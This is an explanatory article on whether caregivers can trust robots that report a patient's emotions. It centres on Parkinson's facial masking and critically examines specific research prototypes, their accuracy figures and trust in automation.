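# Human-robot trust in health care: when to rely on a robot's report of emotion

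## What is a mediating robot, and what does it mean to trust its report?

A mediating robot supports communication between two people. Researchers have proposed them for health care, where illness can break the usual link between what a person feels and what others can see. Some would convey a patient's feelings to a relative or a clinician. Others would help a patient work out what the people around him feel. Any such output is an emotion report, whether it is a spoken sentence, a gesture, a score or an alert, and the recipient has to decide what to do with it.

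In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a man with Parkinson's disease sits at the kitchen table after his grandchildren have gone home. He has enjoyed the afternoon, but his face doesn't show it. His lips are slack, and he stares and hardly blinks. His wife thinks he looks gloomy. She asks what is wrong, and he answers in a flat voice that nothing is, but she does not quite believe him. A small robot on the table then plays the sentence "He is feeling content." His wife must now choose between the robot's report and what she sees.

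### When the face stops showing the feeling

Neurologists call the husband's symptom hypomimia, or facial masking. *The Story behind the Mask* (Bianchini, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a reduction in or loss of spontaneous facial movement and emotional expression. It usually worsens as the disease advances. Blinking slows early, then the lower face moves less and spontaneous smiles fade, and eventually the whole face may become fixed, with the lips parted. The cause is unclear, but severity rises with the loss of dopamine-producing nerve cells, and some studies found that faces moved more after a dose of L-DOPA, the drug that replaces dopamine.

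Masking hides feelings without removing them, according to *Social Symptoms of Parkinson's Disease*, which describes an experiment in which Simons and colleagues gave people a surprise gift. Of the patients with Parkinson's disease, 73% smiled, compared with 84% of healthy controls, but only 36% of the patients produced a genuine smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes. However, Bianchini and colleagues list several ways the disease can disturb emotional processing itself, and they cite studies that link heavier masking to cognitive decline. So although the husband at the kitchen table seems to have a full emotional life behind his still face, some other patients may not.

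Observers tend to read a masked face negatively. *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease* notes that the more severe the masking, the more peers and clinicians see depression, apathy or boredom, whatever the person's actual state. *Stigma and social symptoms in Parkinson's disease*, a scoping review, adds coldness and detachment. Relatives also become less inclined to interact with a patient as the masking worsens. In *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen write that people with Parkinson's disease can report their inner states accurately, but that listeners, like the disbelieving wife, often ignore what they say when the face does not move with it.

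Other conditions produce the same gap. Alzheimer's disease can also reduce facial expression, and *Facial emotion expressivity in patients with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease* suggests that part of the cause may be facial apraxia, a difficulty in making facial movements that is not due to muscle weakness. Dementia can also impair a person's ability to say what he feels, so a relative may learn less from both his face and his words. Severe paralysis can leave someone with a clear mind unable to move his face or speak.

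A robot could also report other people's emotions to the patient. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020), in *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, give the example of children with autism who struggle to decode those emotions. People with Parkinson's disease can also need this help. Nearly all the studies that Bianchini and colleagues reviewed on the question found some association between a patient's reduced expression and poorer recognition of expressions in others.

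### Where the idea came from

A joint project of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Tufts University developed the plan for a robot go-between for patients with facial masking. The US National Science Foundation funded the project, and the investigators described it in 2014. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, had earlier worked on software to restrain lethal action by military robots, including a component that used artificial guilt to limit a machine's behaviour. With Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist, and Linda Tickle-Degnen, an occupational-therapy researcher, he proposed extending that software to empathy and compassion. To calculate the amount of "empathy" in a situation, the software would subtract a preset threshold from the situation's emotional force, then multiply the result by a weight for how much the situation called for an empathic response. That number would control the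 robot's own display, so a relative who saw the robot droop in sympathy would need to know that the display was not a measurement of what the patient felt.

Tickle-Degnen, Scheutz and Arkin planned a five-year sequence of increasingly complex robots. A "courier" would conduct simple scripted interviews. An "observer" would follow a person through daily tasks such as preparing a recipe. A "mediator" would sit in on meetings between client and therapist, with a model of the therapist's tendency to disbelieve a client who claims to be happy but whose face shows no expression. The last step would be an experiment with 40 occupational therapy students and 40 people with early Parkinson's disease, none of them depressed. The team would randomly assign clients with masked (expressionless) faces to meet a student with or without the robot. They expected that, with the robot, these clients would experience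 a level of stigma close to that of clients with expressive faces.

They argued for using a machine on the grounds that machines lack the automatic social biases that lead people to misjudge a masked face. But a robot without those biases can still misread the face, and their proposal was still a plan, with no results. Six years later, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz still described conveying masked emotion as a proposal, and wrote that most work on robots that enhance a patient's social behaviour consisted of observational case studies or concepts.

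Their own contribution was a framework of five functions that a mediating robot could perform for a person with a health condition:

1. Changing how others perceive the person, for example with a reminder that in Parkinson's disease the words are a better guide to mood than the face.
2. Enhancing the person's own social behaviour, for example by displaying an emotion that the masked face cannot.
3. Modifying how others behave towards the person. An experimental robot called Kip1, which Hoffman and colleagues tested with couples, made a fearful gesture when the conversation turned aggressive.
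4. Giving structure to an interaction, as when a robot leads two people through the steps of a therapeutic conversation.
5. Changing how the person feels in company. Pettinati, Arkin and Shim programmed a robot to turn its head towards whoever was speaking, as a sign of listening.

The robot in the kitchen enhances the husband's behaviour by supplying an expression that his face does not. If the wife believes the report, it also changes how she perceives him, so a single report can serve two functions. The framework sorts robots by their social effect and does not cover where their information comes from, although the source matters a good deal for the wife.

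### Courier or interpreter

A mediating robot can act as a courier, which passes on what the patient has chosen to communicate, or as an interpreter, which uses signals such as facial movement or tone of voice to infer a feeling the patient has not communicated and then reports that inference.

Tickle-Degnen and colleagues describe a clear instance of courier work, in which the client presses a button during greetings and the robot quickly expresses the client's feeling. (Their own labels differ. They meant even their "courier" to compute the client's emotional state, and the button belongs to their final "mediator".) If the husband pressed such a button before the robot played its sentence, the wife has heard from her husband through the robot. He may have pressed the wrong button or be sparing her feelings, but she would have much the same doubts about anything he told her directly.

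Now suppose he pressed nothing, and the robot's software classified him as content based on his face and voice. The wife has received a machine's estimate. It can be wrong even when he is sincere, contradict what he has just told her, or reveal a mood he had chosen to keep private. For these reasons, most of the hard questions about emotion reports concern interpreters.

Some designs fall in between. Arkin and colleagues imagined a robot that would learn a patient's psychological states during relaxed conversation at home and later summarise them for a practitioner, including patterns over time such as a persistently depressed mood. The patient would supply the material willingly but would not write the summary, and might not want it sent.

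Shim, Arkin and Pettinati built a robot that compared a patient's modelled embarrassment with a caregiver's modelled empathy and stepped in when the two diverged. As Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz recount, nine older adults watched acted videos of it. They accepted the robot's intervention when it enforced a safety rule, but otherwise found it judgmental and commanding towards the patient. They would have preferred the robot to signal subtly to the caregiver, who could then put things right. The signal they wanted is close to an emotion report, but nine people's reactions to acted scenes are thin evidence.

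A robot acting as a courier and one acting as an interpreter can produce the same words. When the wife hears "He is feeling content," she cannot tell whether her husband sent that message or the software inferred it, unless the robot's design makes the source plain.

### Trust, and what people do with it

The terms for describing her decision come from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where there is uncertainty and something to lose. Other researchers describe it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. For the wife, trust is her willingness to depend on the robot's account of her husband when she cannot be sure it is right and a mistake would hurt one of them.

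Reliance is the behaviour that follows, when she stops asking what is wrong and puts the kettle on. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance because workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own judgement can also affect whether a person relies on a machine. The wife may trust the robot but miss its report because she is on the telephone, or doubt the report but act on it because she is tired.

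Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do for this patient and this kind of report. If the robot is right nine times in ten when it reports contentment but little more than half the time when it reports worry, a wife with calibrated trust accepts "content" fairly readily and treats "worried" as a reason to ask. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that varies with a machine's separate abilities rather than applying equally to the whole machine. Trust can also follow changes over time. If the robot works from facial movement, and the husband's face moves more freely after his medication, it may be reasonable to trust a report made soon after a dose more than one made as the dose wears off.

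Over-reliance means following reports more than their accuracy warrants. In the kitchen, the wife would accept every report of "content" and stop asking her husband how he is. Under-reliance means disregarding reports that are accurate enough to use. She would decide that no gadget can know her husband, and keep treating him as miserable when he is content. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on human use of automation, called these misuse and disuse. Both have caused problems in industry. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

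Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often arise because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. If a husband is seldom distressed, an over-sensitive robot is likely to give his wife more false alerts than correct ones. If she then switches the alerts off, she will miss the correct ones too.

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong output without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence. For example, the wife accepts the robot's report that her husband is content, even though he has twice mentioned that his back hurts. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when no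 alert sounds and she does not notice that he has left his dinner.

Skitka measured both kinds of error with 80 students on a simulated flying task. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Overall, the aid still raised the average score from about 84 correct responses to about 89.

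The students' trust in the aid also differed from their reliance on it. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed it when it was wrong, so their scepticism gave them little protection. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, gives attention the central role in such failures. This may help to explain the students' errors, since a person can doubt a machine in general and still not look at the gauge. Skitka's error rates come from busy students using a joystick and should not be applied to a marriage, but there is no obvious reason why a doubtful spouse would not make the same kind of mistake.

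Philosophers dispute whether "trust" is the right word here. Richard Holton holds that to trust someone is to be ready to feel betrayed if they let you down, whereas a failed machine merely disappoints. For Russell Hardin, the trusted party must have a reason to count your interests among its own. A robot can neither betray the wife nor have such a reason, so on these views she can only rely on it, as she relies on a ladder. Mark Coeckelbergh replies that trust depends on how the robot appears in social life. If it behaves like a good participant, people do trust it, and appearances play a part in trust between humans too. Jonathan Tallant accepts that appearances can produce trust but denies that they justify it. In his example, a girl tricks her brother into thinking that his blackboard is talking to him, and he trusts it when he should not. Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting social robots*,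 takes a position in between, on which people may trust a robot's friendly persona only while they have grounds to think the underlying product is reliable. She points out that the persona can stay the same while the hardware or software gets worse. This seems the most useful position for emotion reports, because a warm voice is no evidence that the robot has read the husband correctly, and the wife still needs a way to find out whether it has.

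### Why an emotion report is hard to check

She could easily check the reports of a pill-reminder robot. If it reports that the noon tablet is still in the box, she opens the box. Anyone can do this, and the contents stay the same long enough to check. After a few weeks of checking, she knows how often the robot is right.

The wife cannot check her husband's contentment in this way. Skitka's students had accurate gauges beside the aid, even if they did not always use them. The wife would normally judge her husband's mood from his face, but the disease has made his face unreadable. By the time she thinks of another test, the mood may have passed, and repeatedly asking how he feels may spoil it.

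Her own impression is a poor test too. Masking misleads her, so an accurate robot would often contradict what she sees, but a faulty robot would too. The disagreement at the kitchen table is therefore very weak evidence of which of them is wrong.

This also affects how her trust can develop. Lee and See say that trust in a machine can rest on information about its performance (its record), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it to do). The record is the most direct guide to accuracy, but for emotion reports it builds up only if someone finds out what the patient really felt. Without it, she has to rely on the manufacturer's account of process and purpose, or on the robot's manner. Lee and See also observe that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, and the recipient of an emotion report is in that position from the first day.

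In early Parkinson's disease, asking the husband how he feels is still a good way to check the robot's report. But his wife has to believe an answer that comes from a motionless face, and the robot seemed useful because she couldn't. A courier may help simply by relaying his own words in a way she believes. If the robot is an interpreter, his answer is her best test of it, and she should ask him often enough to learn where the robot goes wrong.

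How much of this applies depends on the condition. When a robot reports other people's feelings to a person with autism, those people can usually confirm or correct the report immediately. A patient with advanced dementia, or with paralysis that leaves no means of answering, cannot correct the robot, and a relative may have only their own guess to compare with its report.

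## How does a robot arrive at a report of someone's emotion?

When a patient cannot confirm or correct a robot's report of their emotion, it helps to know how the robot produced it. Sensors record data about the patient, software estimates the patient's emotion from the recording, and the robot expresses the estimate as a sentence, a score or a gesture. A mistake in an early step affects every later step, but the recipient sees only the finished report.

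The Tufts half of the project on facial masking built a system whose steps an outsider can follow from start to finish. *Emotion Expression in a Socially Assistive Robot for Persons with Parkinson's Disease* (Valenti, Block and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that picks up a person's speech, infers from the words whether they express something positive or negative, and shows the result through the movements of a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The team used the words because they treated the content of speech as unaffected by the disease. They left out the face, because masking makes it misleading, and the tone of voice, because Parkinson's can flatten that too.

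Suppose the husband at the kitchen table tells his wife, "It was lovely having them here." Before the robot moves, its software has to transcribe the sentence, detect a feeling in the words, smooth the result and choose a gesture.

### Turning speech into text

The speech recogniser must detect where an utterance starts and stops as well as which words it contains. People with Parkinson's disease may pause for a long time in mid-sentence. If the husband pauses after "lovely", the software may treat "having them here" as a separate utterance, which expresses no obvious feeling. In their laboratory, Valenti and colleagues noticed that shorter segments reduced the robot's delay, which averaged no more than 1.5 seconds, but gave the detector less context and made a wrong reading more likely.

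The recogniser can also get the words wrong. If it transcribes "lovely" as "lonely", every later step works on a sentence the husband never spoke. In an earlier version of the system, described in *When your face and tone of voice don't say it all* (Valenti, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2019), the recogniser was too inaccurate to transcribe the test sentences, so the team entered the text directly. For the later prototype, they switched to a recogniser trained on noisy conversational speech and used a microphone to avoid background noise and other speakers. They acknowledged that a working product would have to handle both.

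### Finding a feeling in the words

The text then goes to the detector. *Using topic modeling to infer the emotional state of people* (Valenti, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of building a detector. The simpler way is to count emotional words with a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Its dictionary has about 6,400 words, word stems and emoticons, which the program's developers sorted into categories with the help of human raters. LIWC counts how many words in a text fall into each category. Valenti and colleagues used five categories: positive emotion, anxiety or fear, anger, sadness or depression, and achievement.

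Word counting ignores context. When the wife asked what was wrong, her husband answered that nothing was wrong. If the dictionary lists "wrong" as a negative word, the program counts his answer as negative even though he denied a problem. Many short answers contain no listed words, so the program has nothing to count. The dictionary also needs updating as usage changes and rebuilding for each new language, and its developers did not design it for speech.

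The other method, topic modelling, searches a collection of texts for words that tend to occur together, without starting from a list of emotional words. In interviews with older people, "grandchildren", "dinner" and "visit" might often appear in the same texts, and so might "fall", "stairs" and "doctor". Each group is a topic. Strictly, a topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and each text is a mixture of topics in certain proportions.

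The version the Tufts team used, Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), treats each text as if a writer had produced it by a random procedure. For each word, the writer draws a topic according to the text's topic proportions, then draws a word according to that topic's probabilities. For example, take a text that is 70% family topic and 30% health topic. If "lovely" makes up 2% of the words in the family topic and 0.1% in the health topic, it should make up 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.1%, or 1.43%, of the text. The software starts from the real texts and looks for the topics and proportions that would best explain them.

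Topics carry no emotional labels, so a second program, a classifier, must learn from labelled examples which mixtures of topics go with which feeling. In the 2019 comparison, the classifier calculated the probability that a text described something enjoyable and answered "enjoyable" if it was above 50%. If most of the labelled texts about grandchildren were happy, the classifier will tend to label a new sentence about grandchildren as happy. It can therefore detect a feeling in a sentence with no emotional words, but it may also mistake a man's worry about his grandson for happiness.

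Topic modelling also ignores word order, and the software first removes very common words, which on many standard lists include "not". The wife can't get a useful explanation either, because Valenti and colleagues acknowledge that the topics often make no sense to a human reader.

In the earlier demonstration, Valenti and colleagues tested 16 sentences from interviews on a robot that could smile or frown, and it made the right expression for 14. It smiled at a complaint that something had turned out to be "a big ripoff" and frowned at a remark that some people are helpful when asked. The team had trained the detector only on sentences for which at least 80% of human raters agreed on the emotional direction, and many sentences in ordinary talk are less clear.

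### What the accuracy figures measure

Valenti and colleagues compared the two methods using interviews with 117 people with Parkinson's disease. An interviewer had asked each person to talk about an enjoyable experience and a frustrating one from the past week, and had repeated this at intervals over several months. The software had to tell from the transcript which kind of experience the person was describing.

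The paper's detailed results are much less clear-cut than its summary, which appears to suggest that topic modelling (LDA) is far better for short texts and word counting (LIWC) for long ones. According to the summary, LDA was correct 86% of the time and LIWC 29% on texts averaging 13 words. On texts averaging 303 words, LDA was correct 56% of the time and LIWC 74%.

| Test | Topic model (LDA) | Word count (LIWC) |
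|---|---|---|
| Short texts: share of enjoyable ones recognised | 86% | 29% |
| Short texts: share of all 14 classified correctly | 79% | 64% |
| Long texts: cross-validation on 332 training texts | 56% | 74% |
| Long texts: share of 34 held-out texts classified correctly | 71% | 76% |

LDA's 86% and LIWC's 29% are the shares of enjoyable texts that each method recognised, and don't include the frustrating texts. The test used only 14 short texts, and the published rates fit just one set of counts, with seven texts of each kind. LDA recognised six of the seven enjoyable texts but mistook two frustrating ones for enjoyable. LIWC recognised only two enjoyable texts but classified all seven frustrating ones correctly. Overall, LDA classified 11 texts correctly and LIWC classified nine.

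The two methods made opposite mistakes. LIWC misclassified enjoyment as frustration five times out of seven, which is the mistake the wife already makes when she looks at her husband's face. A robot that used LIWC would often confirm her misreading. LDA's errors leaned towards positive emotion, so a robot that used it would be more likely to miss a bad moment. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this difference, though fourteen texts are too few to establish either tendency firmly.

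The 56% and 74% for the long texts come from cross-validation, in which the researchers divided the training texts into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, rotating through all ten. They had also set aside a tenth of the collection, 34 texts, for a final test. LDA got about 24 of these right and LIWC about 26. The choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method. As the researchers varied the number of topics from 4 to 91, LDA's score on the same 34 texts ranged from 53% to 74%. The paper doesn't mention keeping each person's interviews together when dividing the texts. Many people contributed several, so the software may have been tested on some of the same speakers it was trained on, and it could do worse with a new patient.

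A more basic problem with the labels is that the reference standard, the measure against which researchers score a reading as right or wrong, was the interviewer's question. If the interviewer had asked about an enjoyable experience, "enjoyable" was the correct answer. Nobody recorded what the person felt while speaking, and people can laugh about a frustrating morning or feel sad as they describe an outing they can no longer manage. The study therefore tested whether software could tell which question someone was answering, but the wife wants to know how her husband feels.

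The participants were also favourable cases. They were in the early to middle stages of the disease, had normal mental status, were not depressed, and were interviewed while their medication was working. Valenti and colleagues note that people with a chronic illness, especially if they are depressed, may bring up frustrations even when asked about something enjoyable. The study gives no accuracy figure for such patients, though relatives might most want the robot's help with them.

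### Smoothing the estimate

The 2020 prototype kept topic modelling but replaced the two labels with five levels, from strongly negative to strongly positive. To train it, the team had members of the public read interview transcripts and rate the feeling in each of 7,713 sentences. The raters never saw the speakers, so masked faces could not bias them. The new reference standard was more detailed, but it recorded how strangers understood the words and still did not record how the patients felt. Valenti and colleagues do not report how often the five-level detector was right.

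If the robot simply acted out each reading, it might throw up its arms at one sentence and droop at the next. The team wanted smoother changes, and they also expected the recogniser and the detector to make mistakes. They therefore put a model of a weight on a spring between the detector and the gestures. The weight's resting position stands for neutral feeling. A positive reading pushes the weight one way, a negative reading pushes it the other way, and the spring pulls it back. The further the weight has moved, the harder a reading has to push to move it further. The rule for its motion is:

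acceleration = (−kx − bv) / m + F

Here x is the weight's distance from neutral, v its velocity, m its mass (set to 1), k the stiffness of the spring and F the push from the latest readings. The damping, b, acts like friction. The team set it to 2√(km), the value at which the weight settles back to neutral without swinging past. They tuned the other constants in the laboratory until the robot behaved as they expected, rather than deriving them from measurements of how quickly people's moods change.

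The detector has five levels, numbered 0 to 4. Each new push is a weighted average, 0.6 times the latest reading plus 0.4 times the previous push, which the software converts to a scale from −100 to +100. Suppose the last push was neutral, at 2, and the husband's sentence scores 4. The new push is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2, or +60 on the final scale. If a transcription error makes his next sentence score 0, the push becomes 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3.2 = 1.28, or −36. Without smoothing, it would have been −100.

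The smoothing has softened the mistake without correcting it, so the robot still starts to move towards gloom. If the husband's mood really had collapsed between the two sentences, his wife would see the same muted change, because the spring softens a sudden change of feeling as much as it softens an error.

Each push lasts six seconds. If no new reading arrives by then, the weight and the robot's posture drift back to neutral. The wife therefore cannot tell from a neutral posture whether her husband said something neutral, has stopped talking, or said something the recogniser missed.

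In the last step, the weight's position selects one of seven gestures. Positive gestures have raised arms, a lifted head and quick movements, and negative gestures have a drooping chest, hands near the face and slow movements. When 25 online viewers rated short videos of the gestures, they clearly distinguished positive from negative but had some trouble telling apart the three degrees on each side. The wife could probably see that a report was negative but might not see how negative it was.

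### What viewers made of the robot

Valenti and colleagues then tested the whole system in three online experiments with 161 viewers in total. Each viewer watched a video of an actor describing an enjoyable and a frustrating experience while the Nao moved beside him. The actor imitated a masked face and a flat voice, and his script came word for word from a patient interview that the team had kept out of the training data. Viewers said whether the robot's behaviour was connected to what the actor was saying, and rated how well the gestures matched it.

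| Experiment | Robots compared | Viewers who saw a connection | Average match rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full system / random gestures | 80.7% / 41% | 1.96 / 1.14 |
| 2 | With spring / without spring, reacting to every utterance | 76% / 74% | 1.92 / 1.74 |
| 3 | With spring / without spring, reacting to every third utterance | 85% / 48% | 1.96 / 1.16 |

The differences were statistically significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second. The five-point rating scale must have run from 0 to 4, because the averages and their spread would otherwise be impossible. Even the best version therefore scored about the midpoint.

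The random robot's gestures had nothing to do with the man's words, yet 41% of the people who watched it saw a connection. A wife who feels that the robot "gets" her husband may also be seeing a connection that isn't there, so her impression is poor evidence that the robot's reports are accurate.

The third experiment is the team's main evidence that the spring makes the robot robust to errors, but it tested only missing readings, which might occur when the recogniser fails to pick up an utterance. The team did not give the spring false readings, such as joy in place of frustration, to see whether viewers noticed. Valenti and colleagues propose varying the error rate in a future study.

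The spring helped when readings were missing. Without it, the robot repeated its last gesture until another reading arrived, so it might keep celebrating while the person spoke two sentences of complaint. With the spring, the robot returned to neutral. The smoothing made the display more truthful in this respect, because an out-of-date reading faded.

However, the smoothing also removed a sign that most of the readings were missing. In the third experiment, the robot with the spring reacted to only a third of the man's utterances, yet viewers rated it about as highly as other viewers rated the robot that reacted to all of them. A robot stuck in one pose looks broken, which gives viewers a reason to doubt it, but a smoothed robot looks competent whether its detector is working well or badly. That makes calibrated trust harder unless the robot shows in some other way, such as a confidence display,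 that it has little data.

All three experiments measured how well the gestures seemed to fit the words. The actor was not feeling what he described, so the experiments did not test whether the robot could tell what a patient felt.

The wife hears the same words as the robot, so when her husband calls the visit lovely and the robot raises its arms, she learns nothing beyond what he just said. If she does not believe him, the robot might still help by drawing her attention back to his words. She can also partly check the robot, because if he complains of a rip-off and it looks delighted, she can see that it has made a mistake.

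### Comparing the patient with the caregiver

The other half of the project, at Georgia Tech, tried to measure the gap between a patient's shame and a caregiver's empathy. It assumed that a patient loses dignity when he feels ashamed or embarrassed and his caregiver does not respond with enough empathy. Jaeeun Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes two separate components. The "ethical adaptor" estimates the patient's shame and the caregiver's empathy, and prompts the robot to react with body language if the empathy falls short. The "intervening ethical governor" applies fixed rules in more extreme situations.

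The adaptor needs two estimates, and errors in either one affect the difference between them. If each estimate is typically off by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and the errors are independent, the estimated difference will typically be off by about 28 points, so a robot could easily intervene when there is no real difference.

Shame is also hard to measure in someone whose face does not move. Heart rate may rise with embarrassment, but it also rises with pain or after climbing stairs. In *Towards a Robot Computational Model to Preserve Dignity in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Pettinati and Arkin (2015) laid the basis for a model that would compute a patient's shame. The model is meant for a robot that steps in when it detects a breach of social norms. If the estimate is based on the breach itself, it describes how a typical patient might feel, though some patients would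 not be bothered.

The governor in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) draws cruder inferences. Under its six rules, the robot should intervene if the patient yells, uses foul language, interrupts, stays quiet for too long or leaves his seat before the session ends, or if anyone is in danger. The software would detect yelling by measuring the patient's average volume during the first few minutes and then checking for speech well above it. The robot might respond, "Oh, are you upset little bit?" If the patient is quiet, it might remark that he isn't speaking much and ask whether he feels bad. The caregiver also hears these questions, so they work as reports of the patient's emotion.

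Some of the rules are poorly suited to Parkinson's disease. The quiet rule applies when the patient's volume stays below a threshold, but the disease often makes the voice softer, so a man who is taking full part in the conversation could trigger the rule by mumbling. The rules about anger are based partly on a manual for the outpatient treatment of substance abuse. Five of the six rules monitor only the patient, although the robot was meant to protect him from stigma in his dealings with the caregiver.

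An occupational-therapy expert who reviewed the rules warned that the interventions should not blame patients, and Shim and Arkin revised them. The nine older adults who still found the robot judgmental had watched videos presented on Shim's page as an evaluation of the governor. Their complaint is therefore about the rules and the robot's spoken lines, and is little evidence of whether the adaptor can estimate embarrassment or empathy.

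In *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, a later paper, Pettinati and Arkin (2018) tried to cover both people more evenly by listing signs of trouble for each. A caregiver who looks away or raises her voice might be insensitive, and a patient who says little or glares might be withdrawn or hostile. The software would mark each kind of trouble as present or absent, pick the most important, and choose a response, such as encouraging the caregiver's empathy or cheering up the patient.

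The list also includes people whose emotional cues conflict or who hold back all expression. A contented man with a masked face gives conflicting cues whenever he says something cheerful. The paper does not explain how the software would distinguish his symptom from a problem in the relationship. Pettinati and Arkin planned to test the model against the judgements of human observers but reported no results. Observers who can see the patient are a risky reference standard because masking misleads people too. The Tufts team had avoided this problem by giving its raters only the text.

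### Language models and mood summaries

Language models have since overtaken the Tufts detector in analysing text. A language model trains on very large amounts of text and represents each word based on the words around it, so it can handle "nothing is wrong" as a phrase. In 2020 Valenti and colleagues noted that one such model, BERT, had beaten earlier results on standard tests of sentiment after some additional training, and a robot using a newer model would probably not smile at the rip-off.

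Improving how a model reads text does not solve the problem of the reference standard. If developers score the model against strangers' ratings of sentences, a better score means that it predicts those ratings more closely. When a husband says he is fine to spare his wife's feelings, both the raters and the model may wrongly rate him as fine.

Multimodal models combine words with sound and images. Face and voice are useful evidence of most people's feelings, but adding them brings back the channels that the Tufts team had excluded, which could mislead a model about the husband. His words may be cheerful while his still face and flat voice both suggest gloom. A model that has learned mainly from healthy speakers could then give the wrong answer, and the agreement between face and voice would make that answer look better supported. A developer would need to test such a model on people with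 masking before claiming that it can recognize their emotions.

Research on current care robots has not yet supplied much evidence on whether a robot's account of someone's mood is correct. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, describe a pilot study in which 11 older adults and nine family care partners interacted with Sava, a humanoid Pepper robot trained to help with conversation and emotional support. The researchers were interested in how such robots might support people with mild cognitive impairment rather than in the accuracy of mood reports, which a study of 20 people could not settle. In an August 2026 preprint, Berlinger and colleagues write that no longitudinal datasets yet exist on the use of AI tools by older adults or those who care for them. They also call for a clear distinction between companion robots and surveillance devices.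 A robot that chats with a husband and sends his wife a summary of his mood would be hard to classify as one or the other.

Such a summary could also combine the husband's own answers to a morning question with estimates of how he feels based on how much he talks and moves. If it gave only a single score, his wife couldn't tell how much of it came from his answers.

To produce a summary, the software must also combine many readings into one statement. Averaging reduces random errors but does not remove a consistent bias. The error rates from the 14 short texts in the 2019 comparison can illustrate this, although they are far too uncertain to predict how any real product would behave. Suppose the robot takes 70 readings in a week.

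| | True moments (enjoyable / frustrating) | Topic model's summary | Word count's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good week | 49 / 21 | 48 / 22 | 14 / 56 |
| Bad week | 7 / 63 | 24 / 46 | 2 / 68 |

In the good week, 13 of the topic model's 70 readings are wrong, but its summary is almost perfect because the errors in the two directions nearly cancel. In the bad week they don't cancel, and the summary shows more than three times as many enjoyable moments as the husband had. The word count makes both weeks look miserable. A wife who had checked the topic model's summaries during good weeks would have found them reliable and had no warning that they would make a bad week look better than it was.

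## Does a robot read patients more accurately than families and clinicians do?

To choose between the robot's reading and her own, the wife would need to know how often each is right about her husband. There is good evidence that people misjudge masked faces. The evidence that software does better is much weaker, partly because the results that recent reviews report for Parkinson's disease come from programs that recognise the disease rather than feelings.

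### Four ways to decide who is right

Measured accuracy depends on the reference standard. For emotion, that standard is usually the person's own account, observers' labels, the emotion an actor was asked to show, or a bodily signal such as heart rate.

The person's own account comes closest to what the wife wants to know. In *Emotional cues from expressive behavior of women and men with Parkinson's disease*, Wang and Tickle-Degnen (2018) used a questionnaire to ask 96 patients how strongly they had just felt each of 10 positive and 10 negative states. The questionnaire scores positive and negative feeling separately because the two are largely independent. A high positive score means energy and enthusiasm, and a low negative score means calm. The husband, quietly content after a tiring visit, might score low on both. The robot's report of "content" would then match his negative score but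 not his positive one.

Dementia or tact can stop patients from accurately reporting their own feelings, the standard for judging other readings of them. So can alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings, which Wootton (2021), in *When Appearances are Misleading*, lists among the problems that can accompany Parkinson's disease.

Observers can label the emotions of any patient, including one who cannot speak. But their labels record how the patient looks to other people, which is misleading when the patient has facial masking.

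When actors pose expressions, the researcher knows which emotion each one is meant to show because she asked for it. But the actor may feel nothing, and a posed expression can be much clearer than an everyday one. Studies that Wootton reviews found that patients with Parkinson's disease pose smaller and slower expressions than healthy people do. Software trained on vigorous poses may therefore not recognise theirs.

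Bodily signals such as heart rate do not depend on facial expression or on anyone's opinion. But heart rate rises for many reasons, and Parkinson's disease can disturb the autonomic nervous system, which controls it. Such a signal may show that the husband is reacting to something, but not what he feels about it.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that out of 100 moments, the husband feels content in 80 and low in 20. Observers who watch his masked face label him low in 50 of the content moments and 15 of the low ones, so they agree with him in 45 moments (30 content and 15 low). Three programs would score as follows.

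| Program | Score against the husband's account | Score against the observers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the observers exactly | 45% | 100% |
| Always matches the husband's account | 100% | 45% |
| Always answers "content" | 80% | 35% |

A developer who had only the observers' labels would keep the first program and discard the second. The third scores 80% against the husband's account without reading him, because it always guesses that he is content and he usually is. To judge a claim of "80% accurate," the wife needs to know who supplied the answers counted as correct and how well a fixed guess would have scored.

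### Can anyone infer a feeling from a face?

Even where the face moves freely, scientists disagree about how much it reveals. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and challenged the common assumption that observers can readily infer a person's emotional state from facial movements. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, they concluded that the usual study designs miss real-life differences in how people convey and interpret emotion.

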